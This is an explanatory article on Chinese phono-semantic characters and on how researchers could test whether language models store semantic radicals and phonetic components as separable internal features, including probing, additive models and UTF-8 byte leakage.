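# Do Chinese-trained language models represent the radical and phonetic components of characters as separate internal features?

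## How Chinese characters combine a meaning part and a sound part

Written Chinese uses several thousand characters, each of which stands for one syllable and, usually, one unit of meaning. Most characters contain a part that hints at the meaning and a part that hints at the sound. A language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Qwen and DeepSeek) normally receives each character as an arbitrary number that shows neither part. Yet models trained on Chinese text handle the meanings of characters well and can often give their pronunciations. They could do this with separate internal representations of the two parts, or with a single representation of each whole character. Telling these possibilities apart requires understanding how characters combine the two parts, which is less regular than textbook examples suggest.

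The character 铜 means "copper". Its left side, 钅, is a narrow form of 金, "metal". Its right side, 同, means "same" as a character on its own, but here it is used for its sound, since 同 and 铜 are both pronounced tóng. This spelling is pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin sounds in Latin letters. A Mandarin syllable has an initial (the opening consonant, here t), a final (the rest, here ong) and a tone (a pitch pattern, shown by the accent). Like the initial and final, the tone distinguishes words, so tóng and tòng are different words.

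Linguists call a character like 铜 a phono-semantic compound. Its semantic radical, 钅, hints at its meaning, and its phonetic component, 同, hints at its sound. Characters that share a phonetic component form a phonetic family. The family of 同 includes 桐 (tóng, a kind of tree, with 木 "tree"), 筒 (tǒng, a tube, with a bamboo radical on top) and 洞 (dòng, a cave, with 氵 "water"), whose pronunciation has drifted from that of 同.

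This design arose because early writers had too few characters. They often borrowed an existing character for another word that sounded the same. For example, the verb mù, "to wash one's hair", sounded the same as 木 (mù, tree). Adding the water radical to 木 gave 沐, which distinguished the verb from "tree".

The estimates here of the share of Chinese characters that combine a meaning part and a sound part range from 76% to 95%. The usual figure is 81%, from a 1993 count by Li and Kang cited in *Evaluating Transformer Models and Human Behaviors on Chinese Character Naming* (Ma and Gao, 2023). What appear to be the raw numbers, 5,631 of 7,000 common characters, are in *Will the embedded semantic radicals be activated when recognizing Chinese phonograms?* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2025). *Hong Kong Chinese character psycholinguistic norms* (Su, Yum and Lau, 2022) classes 3,327 of 4,376 traditional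 characters used in Hong Kong, or 76%, as compounds of this kind. *Optimizing the Learning Order of Chinese Characters* (Loach and Wang, 2016) puts the share at around 90%, and *The Phonograms’ Genuine‐Character Status* cites a figure of 95%.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different sets of characters, such as a big historical dictionary or a list of everyday characters, but more because they use different criteria. Most counts include any character that was originally built from a meaning part and a sound part. A stricter count includes only characters whose parts still indicate meaning and sound in modern Mandarin, which lowers the share to about 57% of 7,000 common characters. The stricter figure is arguably more relevant to language models, because they learn from modern text. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (2024) annotated 100 characters by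 hand and found, in line with the broader counts, that most combine a single meaningful part with others that hint at pronunciation.

### Components, semantic radicals and dictionary radicals

The word "radical" is confusing in this literature because writers use it for different things. A component is any recurring part of a character, whatever its function. A semantic radical is a component that hints at the meaning of the character it appears in. A dictionary radical is one of the 214 traditional headings under which dictionaries file characters, a system that dates from a dictionary of 1615. Many papers also call the phonetic component a "phonetic radical", and *Inference-only sub-character decomposition improves translation of unseen logographic characters* (2020) reserves "radical" for a part that cannot be broken down further.

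Every character has exactly one dictionary radical, which is usually also its semantic radical. The Unihan database, which the Unicode Consortium maintains, records a dictionary radical for every character it covers, as Haralambous (2011) describes in *Seeking Meaning in a Space Made out of Strokes, Radicals, Characters*. This makes it a convenient source of ready-made labels. The labels can mislead researchers when the dictionary radical is not the semantic one. For example, dictionaries traditionally file 舅 (jiù, maternal uncle) under 臼 (jiù, a mortar), which supplies the sound, while the meaning part is 男, "man", underneath. Showing that a model represents the dictionary radical of 舅 would therefore show that it represents something about the sound part, or possibly just the character's place in the dictionary. A model could pick up that place from Unicode, the standard that numbers characters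 for computers, because its numbering largely follows dictionary-radical order.

The same component can also give the meaning in one character and the sound in another. Ma and Gao broke 4,341 left-right compounds into 660 distinct components, of which 46 served only as semantic radicals, 493 only as phonetic components, and 121 as both. For example, 木 gives the meaning in 材 (cái, material) and the sound in 沐. Similarly, 口 (kǒu, mouth) gives the meaning in 吐 (tǔ, to spit) and 吗 (ma, a spoken question particle), but the sound in 扣 (kòu, to fasten). The traditional analysis treats both 力 "strength" and 口 as meaning parts in 加 (jiā, to add). In 架 (jià, a shelf), 加 supplies the sound, so 口 is only a piece of the phonetic component.

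An internal feature that responds to every character containing 口 would represent a shape. A feature for the semantic radical would have to respond to 吐, where 口 is the meaning part, but not to 扣, where 口 is the sound part.

Components can also change shape with position. The heart character 心 becomes 忄 on the left of a compound, and fire, 火, becomes four dots, 灬, at the bottom. One shape can also have two origins. The component 月 is "moon" in some characters and a compressed form of 肉, "flesh", in many others, so Jiang and colleagues excluded it from their experiment. The 月 on the left of 肿 (zhǒng, swollen) comes from "flesh", which is a rather good hint at the meaning. Chu, Fang and Knight (2020), in *Learning to Pronounce Chinese Without a Pronunciation Dictionary*, read it as "moon" and call it a loose hint.

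### How well the radical predicts meaning

A character is transparent if its semantic radical fits its meaning and opaque if it doesn't. 吃 (chī, to eat) is transparent because it has the mouth radical. 骄 (jiāo, arrogant) is opaque to a modern reader because its radical means "horse". In an example from Su and colleagues, 樹 (tree) and 權 (power) share the radical 木, but only 樹 is transparent.

Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Reading-Related Skills Associated With Acquisition of Chinese as a Second/Foreign Language*, report that the radical's link to the character's meaning is transparent in about 58% of the characters taught in Chinese primary schools, partly transparent in 30% and opaque in 9%. They class 猎 (liè, hunting), whose radical means "animal", as partly transparent and 略 (lüè, brief), whose radical means "field", as opaque. Loach and Wang, citing a survey of 2,570 school characters by Shu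 and colleagues, say that 88% of compounds have a meaning part "clearly related" to the meaning. That is the sum of the transparent and partly transparent shares, so "clearly" seems too strong if both figures come from the same survey.

The boundaries between these groups are a matter of judgment. *The Phonograms’ Genuine‐Character Status* lists 嗅 (xiù, to smell), which has a mouth radical, as opaque, but someone else might put it in the middle group. Su and colleagues avoided sharp boundaries by asking 20 native Cantonese speakers to rate how well the radical fits the meaning for 3,126 compounds. Their review of earlier work also notes that transparent characters tend to be more concrete and easier to picture. In one study they review, the advantage for transparent characters disappeared after the researcher controlled for how easily readers could picture the meaning. A test that finds a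 difference between transparent and opaque characters inside a model might therefore be detecting concreteness.

When a radical seems unrelated to its character's meaning, the reason is usually historical. The character 骗 (piàn, to deceive) contains the horse radical because it once meant jumping onto a horse, and 况 (kuàng, situation) contains the ice radical because it once meant cold water. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* says that, more generally, individual characters lost their original meanings as Chinese shifted from single-character words to words that mostly have two or more characters.

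### How well the phonetic component predicts sound

The sound hints are weaker. The standard illustration is the family of 青 (qīng), a colour word that covers blue and green.

| Character | Sound | Meaning | Semantic radical | What it shares with qīng | Class, ignoring tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 清 | qīng | clear | 氵 water | the whole syllable | regular |
| 请 | qǐng | to ask, invite | 讠 speech | initial and final | regular |
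| 倩 | qiàn | pretty | 亻 person | initial | partly regular |
| 精 | jīng | refined | 米 rice | final | partly regular |
| 猜 | cāi | to guess | 犭 animal | neither initial nor final | irregular |

A regular character has the same initial and final as its phonetic component. A partly regular one shares only the initial or only the final, and an irregular one shares neither. Ma and Gao use this scheme, calling partly regular characters "alliterating" if they share the initial and "rhyming" if they share the final. Of the 4,281 compounds they used to train models, 42.7% were regular, 7.8% alliterating, 23.6% rhyming and 25.9% irregular.

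Other writers count tone. Haralambous calls a character regular only if it matches its phonetic component completely, and semi-regular if it matches in everything but tone, so 请 is semi-regular under his definition. Figures that look comparable therefore often aren't. Chen and Zhao give 39% regular, 26% semi-regular and 15% irregular for school characters, and *Unveiling the intensity–ambiguity relationships among affective and lexico-semantic variables in Chinese characters* reports that 34–40% of characters sound the same as their phonetic component. The 1993 count of common characters found that about 38% matched fully, including tone, and another 18% matched in all but tone. If tone is ignored, about 56% are regular, well above Ma and Gao's 42.7%. Ma and Gao's sample contained only left-right characters, many of them very rare, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

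Families, like individual characters, vary in regularity. Ma and Gao measure this by saliency, the fraction of a family's members that are regular. They list twelve members for 青, four of them regular, which gives a saliency of 4/12, or 0.33. They class one of the twelve, 靛 (diàn, indigo), as irregular, but in the usual analysis 青 gives its meaning, a blue dye, and 定 (dìng) gives its sound. Without 靛, the saliency would be 4/11, or 0.36. The change is small, but including 靛 would confuse a test for the sound of 青. Another member, 靓, can be read liàng or jìng, and its class depends on the reading.

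Sound change explains most of the mismatches between characters and their phonetic components. Characters that share a phonetic component sounded alike when they were created, but their pronunciations diverged over the next two or three thousand years. For example, 逾 (yú, exceed), 输 (shū, lose) and 偷 (tōu, steal) share the component 俞, and reconstructions of Old Chinese give all three nearly the same syllable. The script reforms of the People's Republic made some phonetic components more reliable and removed others. The traditional character for "bell", 鐘 (zhōng), has the component 童 (tóng), while the simplified 钟 has 中 (zhōng), which matches its pronunciation exactly. But in the simplified character 鸡 (jī, chicken), the phonetic component was replaced by 又 (yòu), which indicates neither its sound nor its meaning. Any statistic for the simplified script therefore needs checking before anyone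 applies it to the traditional one.

*Properties of School Chinese*, a survey of 2,570 school characters, found that characters taught in the first two grades have fewer strokes than later ones but are less likely to be regular or transparent. These early characters are largely everyday ones, so they should also dominate a model's training text. For many of the most common characters in that text, the parts are therefore a poor guide to sound or meaning, and memorising the whole character works better.

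### What a component-reading rule can achieve

Chu and colleagues tested how well a character's sound part predicts its pronunciation, using the known pronunciations of the 2,000 most common characters to predict those of the next 1,000. They guessed that each new character sounded the same as its second part, usually the one on the right. This gave the right syllable 25% of the time ignoring tone and 17% of the time including it. Always guessing yù, the most frequent syllable in the test set, was right 2% and 1% of the time. When matching only the initial or final also counted as correct, as with bāo for 炮 (pào, cannon), the rule was right 39% of the time, compared with 19% for always guessing yù.

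The 25% is a limited measure of how well phonetic components predict pronunciation, because the rule doesn't identify which part is the phonetic one. In 鸦 (yā, crow), the sound part 牙 (yá) is on the left and 鸟 (niǎo, bird) is on the right, so the rule guesses niǎo. The test also included characters that aren't compounds. Chu and colleagues also tried taking whichever of the two parts gave the better guess, which raised the scores only to 28% and 19%. Choosing the better part requires knowing the answer, so those figures are a ceiling for rules that copy the sound of one part. A rule that used patterns across characters could do better, since characters with 青 on the right, for example, often sound like jing.

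Chu and colleagues also built a table of each character's most frequent pronunciation and applied it to running text. Ignoring tone, it was right 99.1% of the time. Reading Chinese aloud therefore hardly requires components if the characters are familiar. Even perfect pronunciation of familiar characters is no evidence that a model represents their phonetic components. The evidence has to come from looking inside the model or from testing it on characters whose pronunciation it could not have memorised, where the score to beat is 25%.

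### How decompositions are written down, and why they disagree

Every test of components needs a list of the parts in each character. The common notation is the ideographic description sequence, which puts a layout symbol in front of the parts. The symbol ⿰ means "left and right", so 铜 becomes ⿰钅同. The symbol ⿱ means "top and bottom", so 想 (xiǎng, to think) becomes ⿱相心. Some parts can be divided further. For example, 相 is ⿰木目, so the full sequence for 想 is ⿱⿰木目心. Haralambous describes twelve layout symbols, ten that join two parts and two that join three. Several studies of language models and translation systems use CHISE, an open database that provides these sequences for characters from China, Japan and Korea.

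Breaking a character down completely can split its phonetic component. The phonetic component of 想 is 相 (xiāng), but a full breakdown leaves only a tree, an eye and a heart. A full breakdown of 铜 (copper) also splits its phonetic component, 同, which contains 口 (mouth), so a "contains mouth" label would include copper. Loach and Wang trace 照 (zhào, to illuminate) through several levels. It consists of fire under 昭 (zhāo), which contains 召 (zhào), which contains 刀 (dāo, knife). 昭 and 召 share both the initial and the final of 照, while 刀 shares only the final, so there is a sound hint at every level. Chu and colleagues stop at the top level, using decompositions from Wikimedia Commons that give each character at most two parts. Haralambous continues until only dictionary radicals and a few leftover strokes remain, and notes that the result may not be unique.

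These notations record how components are arranged, but not their function, so nothing in ⿰钅同 marks 钅 as the meaning part. *Inference-only sub-character decomposition* suggests that the layout symbols may help in guessing each part's function. Position is informative: Ma and Gao found the phonetic component on the right in 80% of their left-right compounds, and *Seeking the neural representation of statistical properties in print* reports that 63% of all compounds have meaning on the left and sound on the right. Labelling by position alone would still get a large minority wrong. Sometimes the visual split doesn't match the functional one. 腾 (téng, to gallop) looks like 月 on the left and a single unit on the right, but its phonetic component is 朕, which includes the 月 and part of the right side, while the semantic radical 马 (horse) is in the lower right corner.

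Researchers rely on reference works to decide which component of a character gives the meaning and which gives the sound. Ma and Gao follow *Shuowen Jiezi*, a dictionary from about 100 CE, and Su and colleagues follow a later annotated edition of it. *A stroke-level large-scale database of Chinese character handwriting* uses a modern dictionary of compounds, and its regularity scores come from 53 Mandarin speakers, who rated from 0 to 7 how well a component indicates the sound. These choices can affect results. *Shuowen Jiezi* explains 信 (xìn, trust) as two meaning parts, a person and speech, but most scholars now think the person, 人 (rén), was there for its sound. If a model represented 人 as the phonetic component of 信, a test would score that as correct under the modern view and wrong under *Shuowen Jiezi*.

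Disputed characters like these are probably a minority. They would not hide a strong effect inside a model, but they might hide a weak one. Results are more trustworthy if they hold under two independent sets of labels rather than one, particularly where the label depends on a component's function.

### Evidence from human readers

Human readers register components and their positions, at least in a statistical sense. In *The Representations of Chinese Characters* (2022), 41 native Mandarin speakers read words in a brain scanner while looking out for animal names. The researchers chose characters whose components differ in combinability, roughly the number of characters a component can appear in. Patterns of brain activity followed this number, and the match was better when the count included only characters with the component in the same position. The effect appeared in frontal and parietal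 regions on both sides of the brain. The study did not compare meaning parts with sound parts, so it does not show whether the brain keeps the two separate.

The evidence is mixed on whether the radical's meaning becomes active during reading. Jiang and colleagues review an imaging study in which characters with a hand radical activated the brain's movement-planning area more than characters with a water radical. Invented characters with the same radicals produced no such difference, which suggests that the response came from the meaning of the whole character. In their own behavioural experiment, 117 readers saw a character such as 嫌 (xián, to dislike), which contains 女 "female", and then had to decide whether 男 (male) was a real character. Only the embedded radical connects the two characters in meaning. Readers responded faster to such pairs only when the first character was rare and the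 second appeared half a second after the first appeared. There was no effect at a tenth of a second or at a full second. If human readers use a radical's meaning mainly for rare characters, models might plausibly do the same, although text-only models don't receive the strokes that readers see.

### Tokens, embeddings, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens. A token may be a whole character, several characters or a fragment of one, and each has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up an embedding, a list of numerical values learned during training. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. If 铜 has its own token, the embedding is the first place where the model could represent anything about metal or the sound tóng.

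The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer combines the information at one position with information from other positions and produces an updated list of values, called the hidden state. Unlike the embedding, the hidden state can reflect context. For example, 长 means "long" when pronounced cháng and "to grow" when pronounced zhǎng, and readers can tell which is meant only from the surrounding words. A model's representation of a character's sound may therefore be clearer in a middle layer than in the embedding.

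This question concerns models trained on a large amount of Chinese text, whether or not they also learned other languages. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek are families of large models that generate text by predicting the next token. Both learned from a great deal of English as well as Chinese. Chinese BERT models are older and much smaller. They follow BERT, a design Google published in 2018, and learn by filling in missing tokens from the text on both sides. Most of them give nearly every Chinese character its own token. Researchers can download models of all three kinds and read the hidden states directly.

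## What it would take to call the two parts separable features

Saying that a model has "separate features" for the two parts of a character could mean only that a classifier can detect each part, or that changing the model's representation of one part leaves the other unchanged. Four characters can show the difference. 铜 (copper) and 铂 (platinum) have the metal radical 钅, while 桐 (paulownia, a tree) and 柏 (cypress) have the wood radical 木. 铜 and 桐 share the phonetic component 同, and 铂 and 柏 share 白 (bái, white). The table gives each character an invented hidden state of three numbers, though real hidden states have thousands.

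| | Phonetic component 同 (tóng) | Phonetic component 白 (bái) |
|---|---|---|
| Metal radical 钅 | 铜 tóng, copper: (3, 4, 1) | 铂 bó, platinum: (3, 0, 1) |
| Wood radical 木 | 桐 tóng, paulownia: (1, 4, 1) | 柏 bǎi, cypress: (1, 0, 1) |

In this invented model, the first number depends only on the radical and the second only on the phonetic component.

### Features as directions

A hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, and researchers usually model it as a direction in that space. In the table, going from wood to metal always adds (2, 0, 0), so the radical has a direction. A linear classifier identifies the radical by taking a weighted sum of the numbers. Here the weights (1, 0, 0) are enough, and a sum above 2 means "metal". A property with many values, such as which of more than a hundred radicals a character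 has, generally needs several directions, which together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers only some. The strong version has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) shows that two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that models use such circles to count forward from a given day. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction captures it, although a small subspace does. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it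 covers.

Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs. The result can depend on which feature is tested. In a model trained on Othello games, linear classifiers identified black and white pieces 62–75% of the time, but identified "my" and "your" pieces 99% of the time. A model of Chinese might similarly represent "is a metal" clearly and "contains 钅" poorly, or the reverse.

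The word "linear" also covers several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates the claim that a feature is a constant offset between states from the claims that a linear classifier can read it, that it is one term in a sum, and that it is a subspace. Evidence for one claim need not support the others.

### Four increasingly strict criteria

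The weakest criterion is that a linear classifier, usually called a probe, can read out each part after training on labelled characters. A fair test needs controls for what the probe could have memorised, and even then success is weak evidence of how the model organises the information. If the state of platinum were (1, 0, 5) and that of cypress (3, 0, 1), with copper and paulownia unchanged, the radical would no longer have a consistent direction. A probe could still separate the metals from the trees by adding the first number, the third and half the second, and calling the character a metal if the total exceeds 5. A linear classifier can split any four points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie in one plane.

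The next criterion is that the readout works for combinations the classifier was not trained on. A researcher trains a metal-or-wood classifier on the characters for copper and paulownia, which share 同, and tests it on those for platinum and cypress, which share 白. The test characters need not be new to the language model, whose training data certainly included the word for platinum. With the states in the table, the classifier learns that a first number above 2 means metal, and it gets both new characters right. With the rearranged states, it gets both wrong.

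Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, used this kind of test on recordings from two monkeys that performed a task equally well. While the first monkey was viewing the cue, a classifier could read the current rule from its neural activity, but a classifier trained under some conditions did no better than chance under others. In the second monkey, the classifier did transfer across conditions. Good behaviour and a readable property are therefore compatible with quite different internal arrangements. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found the same gap in image models trained on an intermediate share of the possible combinations of properties. Probes could read each property almost perfectly from the models'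 features, but the models themselves identified properties in new combinations only 60–80% of the time.

A stricter criterion is that the two parts occupy different subspaces. In the table, the radical moves a state along the first dimension and the phonetic component moves it along the second. These directions are at right angles, but separate features do not need to be. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction that a feature adds to a state from the weights that read the feature. Two features can be read separately if the weights for each give zero on the direction that the other adds. Suppose metal adds (1, 0) and 同 adds (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The weights (1, −1) read metal without interference from 同, and the weights (0, 1) read 同 without interference from metal.

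Right angles are also weak evidence when they do appear. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, as Lee and colleagues note. Angles also depend on how the researcher scales the dimensions, as Yao and colleagues show, although whether two subspaces share a direction does not. A measured angle therefore needs a baseline. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.1 between the directions for different visual properties, where 0 means perpendicular. An untrained model scored 0.32, so training had moved the directions closer to perpendicular.

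Engels and colleagues define "separable" differently, saying that a feature splits into two if its parts are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. This definition fits Chinese badly because each phonetic component occurs with only a few radicals, so the two are not independent in the script. A model could store them in completely separate subspaces and still fail this test.

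The strictest criterion is that researchers can change each part without changing the other. Adding (−2, 0, 0) to the state of copper gives (1, 4, 1), the state of paulownia. If the model uses the radical separately, its answers about the radical should then change from metal to wood, while its answers about 同 stay the same. This criterion tests what the model uses, whereas the other three concern only what its states contain. What a model uses and what its states contain can differ even for simple properties. The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* describes a direction in a model's embeddings that tracks the number of letters in each token. A reader removed that direction from a small model and found almost no effect on where the model placed line breaks, although the author had seen a large effect in another model.

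Two features can occupy different subspaces and still not be independently controllable. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this in two English-language models with four sentence properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interact. But changing one feature often altered several properties. On average, the effect on the intended property was 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on all the unrelated ones. That ratio is a harsh measure because the combined effect adds up many small changes, but it shows that a test on Chinese has to measure both the radical and the phonetic component after every change.

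### The additive model

The simplest model that would meet the first three criteria treats a character's hidden state as a sum:

h(c) = mean + radical vector + phonetic vector + remainder

h(c) is the hidden state for character c at a chosen layer, and the mean is the average hidden state over all the characters. Characters with the same radical share a radical vector, and characters with the same phonetic component share a phonetic vector. The remainder is what the other three terms leave out. A component that can play both roles, such as 木, gets one vector as a radical and another as a phonetic component.

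*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of model for phrases such as "a blue bike" and points out that the vectors are not unique, since adding the same vector to every radical vector and subtracting it from every phonetic vector leaves their sums unchanged. Requiring the radical vectors to sum to zero, and the phonetic vectors to do the same, makes them unique. For the four invented states, the mean is then (2, 2, 1), metal is (1, 0, 0), wood is (−1, 0, 0), 同 is (0, 2, 0) and 白 is (0, −2, 0).

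If the remainders are zero, three of the characters predict the fourth:

h(铜) − h(桐) + h(柏)
= (mean + metal + 同) − (mean + wood + 同) + (mean + wood + 白)
= mean + metal + 白
= h(铂)

Subtracting paulownia from copper cancels 同 and leaves the difference between metal and wood. Adding that difference to cypress replaces its wood with metal. In numbers, (3, 4, 1) − (1, 4, 1) + (1, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 1), which is the state of platinum in the table. This is the same arithmetic as the well-known "king − man + woman ≈ queen".

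Now suppose that platinum's real state is (3, 0, 5), because the third number records something specific to platinum, such as its use in jewellery. The prediction is still (3, 0, 1), which is 4 away from platinum but only 2 away from cypress. A search for the nearest character would therefore return cypress, one of the inputs. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) reports errors of this kind in Llama-2-7b, a mostly English model.

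A summary score can be high despite such a failure. The best additive fit to the four states, including the new one for platinum, accounts for 87.5% of the variation among them. Four unrelated random states would score about 67% on average, because an additive fit can match two of the three independent differences among four points. In real image models, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found scores of 0.4–0.6 on this scale, where 1 is a perfect fit, against 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline. Those models were partly additive, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

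If the remainder is large, the model may store each character as a whole, so that knowing the parts doesn't help, or it may store the parts along with much else, such as a word's frequency, grammar and typical contexts. In the invented example, ignoring the third number makes the prediction perfect again, which points to the second explanation. Discarding some information also helped in Llama-2-7b. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, Feucht and colleagues got 47% right with the raw hidden states and 80% after a transformation that keeps mainly information about meaning. A different transformation, which keeps information about written form, worked better for spelling changes such as "code" to "coding". A researcher testing Chinese characters would have to choose such a transformation without looking at the test characters, because otherwise the choice itself could produce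 the result.

### Fitting the model when most combinations do not exist

If every radical occurred with every phonetic component, averages would give the best fit, as Trager and colleagues prove. For example, the vector for the metal radical would be the average of the vectors of all characters with that radical, minus the overall mean. But most combinations don't occur in Chinese. Ma and Gao's 4,341 left-right compounds contain up to 167 radicals and 614 phonetic components, which could form about 102,500 pairs, but only about 4% of these are real characters in their set.

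Averaging can give the wrong result when some combinations of radical and phonetic component are missing. Without platinum, the metal average in the table is just copper, (3, 4, 1), while the wood average is (1, 2, 1). The difference is (2, 2, 0) rather than the correct (2, 0, 0), because the metal average now includes part of the effect of 同. Estimating all the vectors together by least squares fixes this. Least squares chooses the vectors that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. This is ordinary regression with a yes-or-no variable for each radical and each phonetic component. It compares metal with wood using characters that share a phonetic component, such as copper and paulownia, and so recovers (2, 0, 0).

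The regression can compare two radicals only if some chain of shared components links them. A character whose phonetic component occurs nowhere else contributes nothing, because its phonetic vector can be fitted to match it exactly. Even three linked characters, such as copper, paulownia and cypress, fit perfectly whatever their states are. Adding platinum, which shares its radical with copper and its phonetic component with cypress, provides one real check. In general, if all the characters are linked, the number of independent checks is the number of characters, minus the number of radicals and phonetic components, plus one. For Ma and Gao's set that comes to about 3,560, which is plenty.

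The most convincing test is to leave some characters out, fit the model on the rest and predict the states of the characters left out. Each omitted character's radical and phonetic component must still occur in the characters used for fitting. The predictions should be more accurate than those from a model fitted to shuffled component labels. Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove that if states are exactly additive and the vectors are sufficiently independent, a classifier trained on two combinations per value can correctly classify all the others. With two combinations per value, image models exceeded 90% accuracy on some properties but did much worse on others.

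Their experiments also give a reason to doubt that language models would be additive. Image models trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing more than about three quarters of the possible combinations, and below 10% they learned poor features. The comparison is loose, because those models were trained specifically to recognise the properties being combined. But Chinese uses only 4% of the possible combinations of radical and phonetic, so training on it does little to push a model to separate the two.

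### Why success on these four characters would prove little

Even if a real model predicted platinum perfectly from the other three characters, that would be only one check, and components might not explain the result. Copper and platinum are metals, and paulownia and cypress are trees. A model that learned these meanings from text, with no information about written form, would have the same metal-to-wood direction. The phonetic components raise a similar problem. 铜 and 桐 are both pronounced tóng, so a direction for that syllable would look just like a direction for 同. 铂 (bó) and 柏 (bǎi) share an initial, and 柏 is pronounced bó in 柏林 (Berlin). A model that represented only meaning and pronunciation could therefore satisfy all four criteria on these characters.

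Better test characters separate the written component from the meaning or sound it usually indicates. 铜 (tóng, copper) combines the metal radical with the phonetic component 同. A feature for the radical should group 铜 with 错 (cuò, wrong), which has the metal radical but does not mean a metal, and should leave out 汞 (gǒng, mercury), a metal written with the water radical. A feature for the phonetic component should group 铜 with 洞 (dòng, cave), which contains 同 but has a different initial and tone, and should leave out 童 (tóng, child), which sounds the same as 铜 but does not contain 同.

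There are at least five hypotheses about what a model stores, and these characters help to tell them apart.

| Hypothesis | Radical readout | Phonetic readout | Additive prediction of left-out characters | Changing one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character identity only | No better than chance on new characters | No better than chance on new characters | Fails | Has no consistent effect |
| Meaning and pronunciation without form | Accepts 汞, rejects 错 | Accepts 童, tends to reject 洞 | Works for 铂, where the parts fit the meaning and sound; fails for 错 | Changes meaning or sound, but not answers about written parts |
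| Leakage from tokens | Works where characters with the same radical share token fragments | Mostly at chance | Works for the radical at most, and only for characters split into fragments | May have no effect, since the model need not use the leaked information |
| Components stored but entangled | Accepts 错, rejects 汞 | Accepts 洞, rejects 童 | Works partly or not at all | Also disturbs the other part |
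| Components stored separably | Accepts 错, rejects 汞 | Accepts 洞, rejects 童 | Works, at least within the relevant subspaces | Changes only that part |

The most serious rival hypothesis is that the model represents a character's meaning and pronunciation but not its written form, because ordinary training on text encourages a model to learn both. Information about the radical can also leak through a tokeniser that breaks characters into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. For example, 铜 and 铂 share the metal radical, and their standard three-byte codes have the same first two bytes. Only the last column clearly distinguishes entangled components from separable ones, so readouts alone cannot settle the question.

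A model may fit different rows at different layers or for different characters. It could detect the radical from token fragments in its early layers and represent mainly meaning in later ones, or store components for rare characters and whole identities for common ones. A result for one layer and one set of characters therefore may not hold for other layers or characters.

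## How text encoding and tokenisation hide or reveal the radical

Researchers can check much of the leakage hypothesis without looking inside a model, because leakage starts with how software stores text and splits it into tokens. Models trained on a lot of Chinese receive most characters in a form that reveals neither the radical nor the phonetic component. They receive some rarer characters in pieces, which often reveal the radical but almost never the phonetic component.

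### From character to bytes

Unicode gives every character a number, called a code point, which is written in hexadecimal (base 16). The code point of 铜 (copper), for example, is U+94DC. The main block of Chinese characters runs from U+4E00 to U+9FFF and has room for 20,992 characters. Nearly all of them are sorted by the 214 dictionary radicals, and those that share a radical are sorted by the number of strokes outside it. *Sentence Segmentation for Classical Chinese Based on LSTM with Radical Embedding* (2018) used this order to look up each character's radical. Later blocks hold rarer characters, and each block restarts the radical order.

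Most software stores text in UTF-8, a format that turns each code point into one to four bytes of eight binary digits each. An English letter takes one byte and a character from the main Chinese block takes three. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, give the three-byte pattern as 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx. The eight fixed digits mark where a character starts and how long it is, and the sixteen x's hold the code point. For 铜 the conversion goes as follows:

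94DC in binary: 1001 0100 1101 1100
regrouped into 4, 6 and 6 digits: 1001 | 010011 | 011100
with the fixed digits added: 11101001 10010011 10011100
in hexadecimal: E9 93 9C

Only the last six binary digits of the code point go into the third byte, and they have 64 possible values. Every run of 64 code points that starts at a multiple of 64 therefore shares its first two bytes.

| Character | Meaning | Dictionary radical | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
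|---|---|---|---|---|
| 铜 tóng | copper | metal | U+94DC | E9 93 9C |
| 铂 bó | platinum | metal | U+94C2 | E9 93 82 |
| 桐 tóng | paulownia | wood | U+6850 | E6 A1 90 |
| 柏 bǎi | cypress | wood | U+67CF | E6 9F 8F |
| 洞 dòng | cave | water | U+6D1E | E6 B4 9E |
| 筒 tǒng | tube | bamboo | U+7B52 | E7 AD 92 |

The two metals share their first two bytes, E9 93, but the two trees share only the first byte, although they also have the same radical. The wood radical covers just over a thousand consecutive code points, so its characters begin with 17 different two-byte sequences. 柏 has five strokes besides the radical and 桐 has six, so they are 129 code points apart.

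A character's UTF-8 bytes contain almost no information about its phonetic component. 铜, 桐, 洞 and 筒 all contain 同, but Unicode lists them under four different radicals. 桐 and 洞 both begin with the byte E6, but only because that byte covers 4,096 code points. Unicode orders the characters under each radical by their number of remaining strokes, so the bytes weakly indicate how complicated the phonetic component is, but they don't identify it.

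### Where byte groups and radicals disagree

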